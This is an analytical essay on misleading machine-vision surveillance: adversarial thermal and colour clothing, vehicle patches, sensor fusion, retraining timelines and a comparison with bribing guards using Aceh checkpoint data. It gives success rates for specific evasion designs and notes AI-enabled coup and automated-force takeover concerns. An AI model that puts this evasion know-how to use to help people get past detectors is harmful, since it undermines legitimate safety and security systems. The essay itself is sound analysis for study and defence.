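Polished metal has a low emissivity, about 0.15 for the aluminium in one recent design. On a 30°C surface in 20°C surroundings, material with an emissivity of 0.9 would look about 29°C to a thermal camera, and the aluminium would look about 22°C. The difference would disappear if the surface were at the same temperature as its surroundings. Emissivity patterns should therefore work better on a warm person on a cool day than on a truck that has been parked all night.

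### How sensors combine their answers

A second sensor helps only if the system uses it well. Suppose a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar each miss 30% of targets independently, and a pattern raises the camera's misses to 90%. These figures are invented:

| Rule for reporting a target | Missed without pattern | Missed with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors must agree | 22% | 47% |
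| Any one sensor is enough | 3% | 8% |

The second rule is much harder to defeat, but it also passes on every false alarm from all three sensors.

Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and nobody was trying to deceive it. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, at least six times. Each change deleted the record of her earlier movement, so the software couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The software appeared to use whichever sensor had reported last instead of combining them. In a system built this way, a pattern could interfere with predictions merely by making the classification change often.

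### Patterns made for thermal cameras

Designers have responded to thermal cameras with materials that alter the thermal image. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a shirt with patches of aerogel, a very light insulating material. The shirt lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision by 64.6%. A random arrangement of the same material lowered it by 28.3%. Fully insulated clothing lowered it by 22.8%, so insulation alone gave about a third of the effect.

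In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed outdoor figures. They stuck patterns of aluminium foil and insulating tape on people and filmed them with a thermal camera. The table shows how often each pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv5.

| Pattern | Indoors | In a field | In a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Designed for fields | 93% | 91% | 31% |
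| Designed for cities | 94% | 69% | 80% |

A wearer who walked from a field into a city with the wrong pattern would lose most of the protection. The researchers therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so one panel can show either pattern. With the right pattern, the panel hid its wearer 82% of the time in the field and 56% in the city. Its light and dark cells differed by 2–3°C, about what the formula gives for the panel's emissivity range on a surface 10°C warmer than its surroundings.

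Chen and colleagues knew the detector they were attacking, tested one person at a time and did not try to fool an ordinary camera. In digital tests, the pattern had a success rate of 24% against YOLOv8, compared with 81% against YOLOv5.

Fooling ordinary and thermal cameras together is harder. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black T-shirt with a colour pattern under a layer of heat-sensitive dye. A battery-powered pad warms the shirt to about 30°C, and the dye turns transparent within 50 seconds, revealing the pattern to ordinary cameras. The shape of the warm pad confuses thermal cameras.

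Long and colleagues tested the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and an outdoor street, and report success above 80%. Beyond 30 metres the colour pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the heat pattern still worked. The shirt worked at viewing angles within 35 degrees. They support these limits with example pictures rather than success rates at each distance or angle.

The 80% is surprisingly high, because the colour pattern succeeded only 38–54% of the time in digital tests on one standard photo collection, and printed patterns usually do worse than digital ones. Long and colleagues made shirts from their ten best patterns, which may account for part of the gap. A drawback of the dye is that the pattern would presumably appear without the heater on a day above about 30°C.

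A newer design for vehicles avoids heating. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) arranges materials with different colours and emissivities like the segments of a dartboard. Across simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, the patch succeeded 54–59% of the time, compared with about 1% for random patches and 15–21% for an earlier design.

They argue that the pattern keeps its contrast when the air temperature changes, but their calculation counts only the heat that a surface emits. For the 30°C surface described above, leaving out reflected heat makes the calculated contrast between ceramic (emissivity 0.9) and aluminium about eight times too large. A camera can amplify a faint pattern, but the simulations probably overstate how well this one works, and an outdoor test would show by how much.

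Other patches are designed to change how software describes a person. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested one against models that describe thermal images in words. The patch worked indoors at 6 to 11 metres and slightly better outdoors at longer range. An operator looking at the image would still see a person.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

People who review only what the software has detected, as in a watchlist search, can't catch what it missed. For them to notice a hidden target, the system has to flag something unusual even when it hasn't detected a target.

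Zhang and colleagues suggest running the detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each picture. A patch often works only at some sizes, so the results would differ and the system could flag the picture for a person to check. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest the same human check when visible and thermal cameras give conflicting results or when a track breaks off suspiciously.

Both ideas are sensible, but they create more work. If a face recognition system sent an officer 1% of the estimated 18,285 faces at the Ilford deployment, the officer would have to check 183 cases in six hours instead of 12 alerts. That is about one case every two minutes. An attacker could add to this work by creating many doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often such checks would reveal a hidden target.

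Doubtful cases are easier to handle when an officer is standing beside the camera. The officer can see that a face is covered and, in places with mask laws, may be able to act on that alone.

### The life of a trick

A trick works from its first use until every machine it might be used against has been updated. For that to happen, someone has to notice the trick, collect examples, retrain the model and send out the new version.

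Noticing is the least predictable step. Zhang and colleagues call its length "highly variable" and say that it depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks and on statistical alerts. If n people use a trick each day and staff closely check a share c of the footage, the average wait before someone notices is about

1 ÷ (n × c) days

With 1% of the footage checked, a trick that one person uses each day would last 100 days on average before anyone noticed, but only two days if 50 people used it daily. A hiding trick therefore tends to last longer if few people know about it. Operators discover decoys sooner, because a drone that hits one often films it. The best-known patterns are already in public collections, such as the one Zheng and colleagues released, so an operator can train a detector against them before anyone wears them.

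Once someone notices a trick, engineers need pictures of it to retrain the detector. Collecting the thousands of pictures of striped trucks that Todd Humphreys mentioned from drone video could take weeks. Engineers could also paint stripes digitally onto old pictures of trucks, much as Zhang and colleagues retrained a radar detector on simulated reflectors.

For the remaining steps, Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and sending out the software takes hours. Training people to work differently takes further weeks. A conspicuous trick might therefore last roughly two to five weeks against a well-organised army, far less than the six months in Schuyler Moore's example about tyres on aircraft. However, the RAND figures are estimates from 2022, not measurements. Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, did not tell RFE/RL how long its updates take.

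How long a trick lasts also depends on why it works. If a system fails because the paint is unfamiliar, training it on new pictures should largely fix the problem. A mask hides part of the face, and training can't fully recover that information, although some developers greatly reduced their errors on masked faces within months. If a dummy launcher looks just like the real one in a picture, more training pictures won't help, and the operator needs another sensor or a closer look.

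### Can new patterns outrun retraining?

Humphreys expects a cycle in which Russia changes the paint each time Ukraine retrains its software. Ukraine can send one software update to every drone, while Russia has to paint each new pattern onto every truck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an army has 1,000 trucks, each new design works for 21 days after it first appears, and crews start on the next design as soon as they finish the last. At 40 trucks a day, repainting the fleet takes 25 days, so the design stops working before the crews finish. On average, a truck then has working paint about 35% of the time. At 80 trucks a day, repainting takes 12.5 days, and the average rises to about 95%. In a case like this, doubling the painting speed can decide whether the paint is worth having.

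The calculation assumes that every new design is unfamiliar to the retrained model. Zheng and colleagues tested this assumption by retraining three masking defences on their collection and trying them on two patterns outside it, from the 2019 "invisibility cloak" and the adversarial T-shirt. The table gives average precision for people before and after retraining.

| Defence | Cloak, before | Cloak, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
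|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% | 71% | 34% | 64% |
| NAPGuard | 52% | 73% | 50% | 71% |
| Adyolo | 18% | 22% | 8% | 38% |

Two of the three defences learned something general about computed patterns, although Adyolo still missed most people wearing the cloak pattern. PBCAT gives similar evidence, because its training patches looked quite different from the clothing it later resisted. An attacker who keeps making new computed patterns of the same general kind would probably get less from each one.

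Improvised camouflage may be harder to anticipate than computed patterns because it needn't share their features. Engineers could train a detector on trucks in many random colours and textures, but a detector that recognises trucks in almost any paint might also flag more civilian ones.

Operators could also vary their models, so that a pattern computed for one fails on the next. Zhang and colleagues divided the training pictures among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model had fewer pictures to learn from, and accuracy under attack by someone without access to the model was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of them. They recommend reserve models only when theft is likely.

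## Misleading a machine compared with bribing a soldier

An army that hides its trucks for a few weeks may gain all it needs, but someone who has to pass the same camera every day needs a method that lasts. Where people guard the road, that person can sometimes pay to get through. One might hope that fooling machines will serve the same purpose once machines replace the guards. The argument runs as follows:

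1. Rulers have needed soldiers and police, and weak actors can sometimes buy these people's help.
2. Machines don't take bribes.
3. People can mislead machines.
4. Misleading them is cheap, open to weak actors and reliable.
5. Weak actors who face machines therefore keep a lever comparable to bribery.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a machine's error helps the weak actor about as much as a guard's cooperation does. That assumption and the claim of reliability are the weakest parts of the argument.

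### Why rulers depend on their guards

Even dictators rely on other people because military force requires personnel, according to *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. This reliance limits governments, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work. If a government antagonises its police and soldiers too much, or harms the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

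One objection is that this limit has little to do with bribery. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. It presents this as an example of soldiers resisting unlawful or undemocratic orders, and doesn't mention money. A bribe usually buys an exception for one person and leaves the order in force for everyone else. It may even help the ruler, who can pay police less if they collect money from the public.

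The best reply is that one person at a checkpoint can't wait for an army to refuse its orders. NK News' *Bribes, beatings, forced confessions* (2020) reports that former North Korean detainees described having to pay for lighter sentences or to avoid torture before trial. The article covers a Human Rights Watch report based largely on interviews with 22 former detainees and 8 former officials. These payments didn't weaken the government, but they could greatly change what happened to the person who paid.

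Rulers can also tighten human enforcement without machines. Human Rights Watch reports that fences, guard posts, trade restrictions and a standing order to shoot on sight have stopped almost all movement across North Korea's border. So although weak actors have sometimes been able to buy help, they could never count on it.

### What automation takes away

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots to suppress uprisings. Most surveillance systems in use today are far from this. In the French video trial and the London watchlist deployments, software sent alerts to people, who decided what to do.

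Someone could try to bribe the people who run a surveillance system. An operator could dismiss an alert. A clerk who deleted a watchlist entry would help a wanted person more than any single guard on the street could, because every camera that used the list would stop flagging that person.

But few people have that kind of access, and a wanted person seldom knows who they are or meets them. A few operators are also easier to supervise than thousands of officers, especially if the computer logs every change they make. Cameras may make the remaining guards harder to bribe too, since a camera above a checkpoint films the officer as well as the traveller.

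Cameras can also back up human guards. In NK News' *Surveillance state*, experts said that increased Chinese security near the North Korean border, including cameras and watchtowers, had made it harder for escapees to avoid capture. Someone who bribed a guard there would still have to get past the cameras.

The claim that machines don't take bribes is most clearly true of those that operate without human control. The Russian drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so after launch nobody could take over its radio link or pay an operator to call it off. People on the ground could only hide, deceive it or try to destroy it.

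People watched by a drone could hardly have bribed a human pilot either, because bribery requires contact, and a pilot a hundred kilometres away has no contact with them. Automation therefore removes fewer opportunities for bribery in war than in policing, where people meet the officers who control them.

### Guards make mistakes too

There is little doubt that people can mislead machines. Printed clothing has hidden people from detectors that its designers knew, and a patterned umbrella drew consumer drones towards it. People have always been able to mislead guards too. *A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (Brunton and Nissenbaum, 2015) describes a man who robbed an armoured car in Monroe, Washington, in 2008, wearing a blue shirt, goggles and a dust mask. An online advertisement had promised maintenance work to people who came to the same place in the same outfit, and the police found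 thirteen of them there. The police could have ruled them all out within minutes, but the robber needed no longer than that to get away.

A traveller can try to bribe or deceive a guard but can only try to deceive a camera. Replacing the guard with a camera removes one option without adding another.

A defender of the argument can answer that machines make mistakes that guards wouldn't. An unfamiliar paint scheme might confuse software while making a truck more obvious to a person. This is an advantage where nobody checks what the software missed, but a smaller one where officers stand beside the camera.

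### What truck drivers paid in Aceh

The price and reliability of bribes are hard to measure because people usually hide them. So for *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) had local surveyors ride with truck drivers in the Indonesian provinces of Aceh and North Sumatra. The study ran from November 2005 to July 2006, just after a peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh. Drivers usually travelled with an assistant, so the surveyors didn't stand out. On 304 trips they observed more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff.

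An average trip cost about $325, of which roughly $40, or 13%, went on these payments:

| What the driver paid for | Average per trip |
|---|---|
| Passing checkpoints | $14 |
| Joining an army or police convoy | $14 |
| Passing weigh stations | $9 |
| Coupons and other protection fees | $2 |

A trip passed 20 checkpoints on average. At each one the driver typically offered $0.55 to $1.10, or one or two packets of cigarettes. The officer accepted without discussion 87% of the time and otherwise tried to bargain for more.

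These payments were closer to extortion than to bribery. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint transactions. A driver who refused to pay risked a beating, a delay, or a ticket that meant going to court and losing several days of work. Most drivers were paying to continue an ordinary journey. A wanted rebel would have been asking for a much bigger favor, and the study doesn't show what that would have cost or whether a soldier would have agreed.

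The weigh stations are a better comparison, because officials there ignored real violations. In the study, 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit. Only 3% of their drivers got a ticket, and the rest paid to avoid one. But two-thirds of the drivers whose trucks weren't overweight also paid. An official who takes money to overlook an offence can also demand it from people who haven't committed one, which a camera can't do.

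Officials also adjusted their prices. Payments were about 17% higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5% higher for each additional officer. Drivers with more valuable cargo paid more. When the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh, many checkpoints there closed, and officials at checkpoints in neighbouring North Sumatra raised their prices. Olken and Barron's main estimates imply that halving the number of checkpoints on a route would raise the average payment by roughly 45% to 75%.

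These prices support the claim that misleading a machine is cheap. A guard who knows how much a traveller has to lose can ask for a larger bribe, but a fugitive pays the same price for a mask as anyone else.

The figures come from companies that agreed to take part and from trucks carrying cargo, so they don't cover every driver on these roads. Illegal payments were also routine there. A bribe would probably cost more and fail more often where police rarely take money.

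### One bribe or 300 frames

Suppose a camera replaces the soldier at one of these checkpoints. It films at 30 frames a second, and a traveller takes ten seconds to pass, so there are 300 frames. A printed pattern hides the traveller in 99% of them. If the frames are independent and a single detection is enough to raise an alert, the chance of passing unseen is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. To match the 87% of officers who took the first offer, the pattern would have to work in 99.95% of frames, which means failing about once in 2,150. Huang and colleagues' clothing, one of the more successful designs in camera tests, hid people who stood still in about 91% of frames, and that was from detectors its designers knew.

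The 5% could be far too low. If the failures fall in a few passages, or the software needs several detections in a row before it raises an alert, the same pattern could succeed nearly every time. The result depends partly on settings that the traveller can't see and the operator can change without telling anyone.

A traveller who offers a guard a bribe finds out right away whether it worked. When an officer in Aceh rejected an offer, the driver learned that it was too low and could add to it. Someone wearing a pattern to fool a camera can't tell whether it is working and can't improve it on the spot. They may learn that it failed only when police come to the door weeks later.

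A driver in Aceh got through 20 checkpoints by paying about $14 in bribes. On a route with 20 camera checkpoints, a trick that fools each camera 90% of the time would get through all of them on about 12% of trips if the results were independent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If every camera runs the same model and views the traveller from the same position, the trick may fool all of them or none, and the chance could be closer to 90%.

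A low price doesn't help much if failure is expensive. The average cost of an attempt is

C = p + f × L

where p is the price, f is the chance of failure and L is the loss if the attempt fails. Take an invented loss of $1,000. A free trick that fails 10% of the time costs $100 on average, while a $10 bribe that fails 1% of the time costs $20. For someone who faces prison, the price of a mask or a shirt hardly matters compared with how often it works.

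### What a guard can do besides look away

A misled camera either fails to report someone or reports something that isn't there. A bribed guard can do much more:

- **Warn.** A guard can tell someone about a raid before it happens. Marx (2009), in *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, gives the milder example of a supervisor who tells an employee that a drug test is coming.
- **Release.** A guard can free a prisoner. Human Rights Watch describes a North Korean smuggler, Lim Ok Kyung, whom police released after ten days because her husband, a mid-level party member, had good connections. The investigator and guards still beat her, so help from inside the system didn't fully protect her.
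- **Hand over weapons.** A soldier can sell a rifle or leave a storeroom unlocked.
- **Change sides.** A soldier can join the other side and bring along skills, information and perhaps other soldiers.

Weapons and defections can change the balance of power, while a missed detection leaves the ruler with as many cameras and drones as before.

Some ways of attacking machines come closer to this. The patterned umbrella brought two light consumer drones near enough to grab, so its user might have been able to capture one. A decoy that draws a missile makes the enemy waste a weapon, much as a bribed soldier does by deliberately firing at the wrong place.

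The nearest equivalent to a soldier changing sides is a cyber-attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, unlike other forms of attack, a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of an automated force as well as disable it. This requires breaking into the computers that control the machines rather than misleading their sensors, and few weak actors have had the skills to do it. People inside a government might be better placed, and the same paper warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely.

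A guard may also help without taking any money, because he recognises a neighbour or decides that an order is wrong. Marx describes "closet rebels", people who carry out surveillance but work with indifference or secretly cooperate with those they watch. Face recognition software can't sympathise with anyone, and *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) observes that it can't tell whether someone in a mask is a protester or a bank robber.

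### Access, secrecy, reach and risk

The two methods also differ in other ways:

| | Bribing a guard | Misleading a machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it obtains | Any help the guard can give | A missed or false report |
| Access needed | Contact with a guard who will take money | A place in front of the sensor and, for most computed patterns, knowledge of the model |
| Price | Under $1 at a typical Aceh checkpoint, probably far more for a wanted person | Low for a mask or printed pattern, higher for a good decoy |
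| Reliability | High where bribes are routine | Varies with the model, distance, angle and settings |
| Secrecy | The guard knows | No accomplice, but the video may remain |
| Duration | Until the guard leaves or changes the terms | Until engineers update the system |
| Reach | One guard or unit | Possibly every copy of the model |
| Risk | The guard may report the offer or demand more | Police may notice the disguise or find the person later |

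Anyone can wear a mask in front of a camera, while some people have no money for a bribe or can't safely speak to a guard. But a computed pattern works best when its designer has the system's model, and police and armies rarely publish theirs. In the tests on commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and function had no effect.

A guard who takes a bribe becomes a witness who may talk or come back for more money. These risks mattered little in Aceh, where everybody knew about the payments and drivers faced no stigma for making them. A pattern or mask doesn't need an accomplice, but a camera can keep the picture of someone the detector missed. If police store the video, they can search it again with better software and might find that person months later.

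Compared with bribery, misleading a machine looks most attractive for its reach. A design that fools one camera may fool thousands of others that run the same model, while a bribe influences only the guard who takes it. But one software update can also fix all those cameras, and no ruler can replace every corrupt officer overnight.

A trick against a machine also tends to stop working sooner than a bribe once it becomes common. At one weigh station on the road from Banda Aceh to Medan, payments had become so routine that drivers could plan for them. Before setting out, drivers could buy a date-stamped coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16. They then paid the attendants a flat fee of $5.50, however overweight the truck was.

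Publicity may also disrupt a market for bribes. Olken and Barron presented their first results at a press conference in April 2006, and the provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks after the press conference, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter. Other causes may explain part of the drop, since the estimated effect depends on the statistical method.

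Offering a bribe can be dangerous. *When the Guards Guard Themselves* (Marx, 1992) examines how American authorities used undercover methods to control their own officials. Where undercover tests are common, an officer who is offered a bribe can't be sure the offer is genuine and has good reason to report it.

The danger of misleading a machine depends mainly on who else is present and what the law says. Where face coverings are banned, an officer can arrest someone for wearing one, whether or not it fools the software. In war, a crew that trusts paint or a net may take a road it would otherwise avoid, and could be killed if the disguise doesn't work.

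### Resistance and the response to it

The comparison fits into older research on how people resist surveillance. Marx's 2009 article lists twelve ways to defeat a surveillance technique, including blocking a sensor, masking one's identity and distorting the data. Its title refers to people who beat a lie detector by stepping on a tack hidden in a shoe, until examiners told them to take their shoes off. The list also includes "collusive moves with agents", which would cover bribing a guard. Automation largely rules out collusion but leaves most of the other methods available.

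Marx also names four ways in which the people who run surveillance respond, and police and armies use or could use all of them against the methods described here:

- They can improve the technology, for example by retraining a detector on pictures of striped trucks.
- They can create uncertainty by repeating checks, choosing people at random or using deception. A visible camera may be switched off while a hidden one records.
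- They can use several means at once, such as thermal cameras alongside ordinary ones.
- They can make new rules and penalties, such as bans on masks.

Each side keeps responding to the other, and either side's success may be brief. This makes a lasting way to mislead the machine less likely, though a person who needs to cross a border only once doesn't need a method that lasts.

Brunton and Nissenbaum make the best case for tricks that work only briefly. They write about obfuscation, which means deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. Their simplest example is chaff from the Second World War. An aircraft dropped strips of paper backed with aluminium foil and cut to half the radar's wavelength. Each strip returned an echo, filling the operator's screen with false aircraft. The strips soon fell to the ground, but they only had to work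 until the aircraft was out of range.

They describe obfuscation as a "weapon of the weak", a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. In a Malaysian village, Scott studied how people who couldn't safely rebel dragged their feet, pilfered and pretended not to understand orders. Each act achieved little but made things harder for the powerful. The abstract of *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, an earlier paper on obfuscation, likewise lists adding time or cost for the opponent as a possible aim. By that standard, a protester whose mask forces police to spend a day searching through photographs has achieved something, even if the police eventually identify the protester.

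*Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, replies that obfuscation provides at most a "second-best kind of privacy" and seems ill suited to revolutions. It argues that people would be better off with rules that make the companies and governments holding their data handle it safely. Torin Monahan similarly criticizes anti-surveillance makeup for leaving each person to adapt alone. Most bribes have the same limitation, since a driver who pays an officer gets one truck through but leaves the checkpoint in place for the next one.

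Deception can also make surveillance worse for other people. Albert and colleagues imagine the following sequence:

1. A state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest, and protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces, and protesters turn to patterned clothing.
3. The state strengthens its software against the patterns, and protesters try computed eyeglasses.
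4. The state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

The sequence is hypothetical, but parts of it are realistic. Developers greatly improved recognition of masked faces during the pandemic, though people weren't wearing the masks in protest. By the end of the sequence, even people who never wore a disguise face more invasive surveillance. Catching a corrupt guard may lead a state to tighten discipline, but discovering a trick lets it improve every copy of its software.

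Albert and colleagues conclude that making a model harder to fool is a political choice as well as a technical one. A defence that stops criminals from fooling a system can also stop dissidents, or photographers who alter protest pictures so that software is less likely to find the faces. They recommend that companies refuse customers with poor human rights records and not help clients strengthen systems where civil liberties are at risk. Companies could also design systems to log how customers use them and include features that disable them after misuse.

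One difficulty is that more robust models can also protect bystanders, since a drone that is harder to fool might be less likely to attack the wrong vehicle. The recommendation partly addresses this by focusing on the customer, so a company could still make its models more robust for other uses. But it depends on companies turning down business, and Albert and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures have done little to stop authoritarian governments from misusing spyware.

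### Strong actors use the same tricks

The argument also relies on the assumption that misleading machines mainly helps the weak. Military evidence gives little support for this, because the best-documented users are state armies. Russia painted its trucks and sent foam decoys alongside its attack drones, Ukraine built wooden rocket launchers, and Yugoslavia set out mock tanks. Some of these armies were weaker than their opponents, but all had soldiers, workshops and money that a protest group lacks. State armies may be prominent in the evidence partly because their cases are more likely to be recorded.

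Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that powerful actors use obfuscation too. During protests over Russia's 2011 parliamentary elections, thousands of automated Twitter accounts flooded the protesters' hashtag with nonsense and patriotic messages until people could no longer use it to organise. In Mexico in 2012, supporters of the more powerful side used about 30 such accounts to silence protesters. The accounts repeated a protest hashtag so often that they misled Twitter's spam filter into removing it from the list of trending topics.

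They argue that the weak still have more use for these methods, because the powerful usually have better ones, such as lawyers, secure telephones and force. This argument is convincing for ordinary surveillance. A government doesn't need to hide its officials from its own face recognition system, because it can leave them off the watchlist. The argument is less convincing in war, where even a strong army can't switch off the enemy's sensors and has to hide from them.

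Rulers' forces could also deceive machines used by weak opponents. Cheap drones with machine vision may help rebels find armoured vehicles, but the army can disguise the vehicles with nets and paint and set out dummies. It can also buy the same commercial drones and test its disguises on them beforehand, while the rebels may never be able to examine the army's software. Police officers who cover their faces at protests likewise make it harder for the public to identify them from photographs.

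In the longer run, the ruler might be the one facing an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build one from scratch. The ruler's troops would then have as much reason as any rebel to mislead machines, and probably more money for it.
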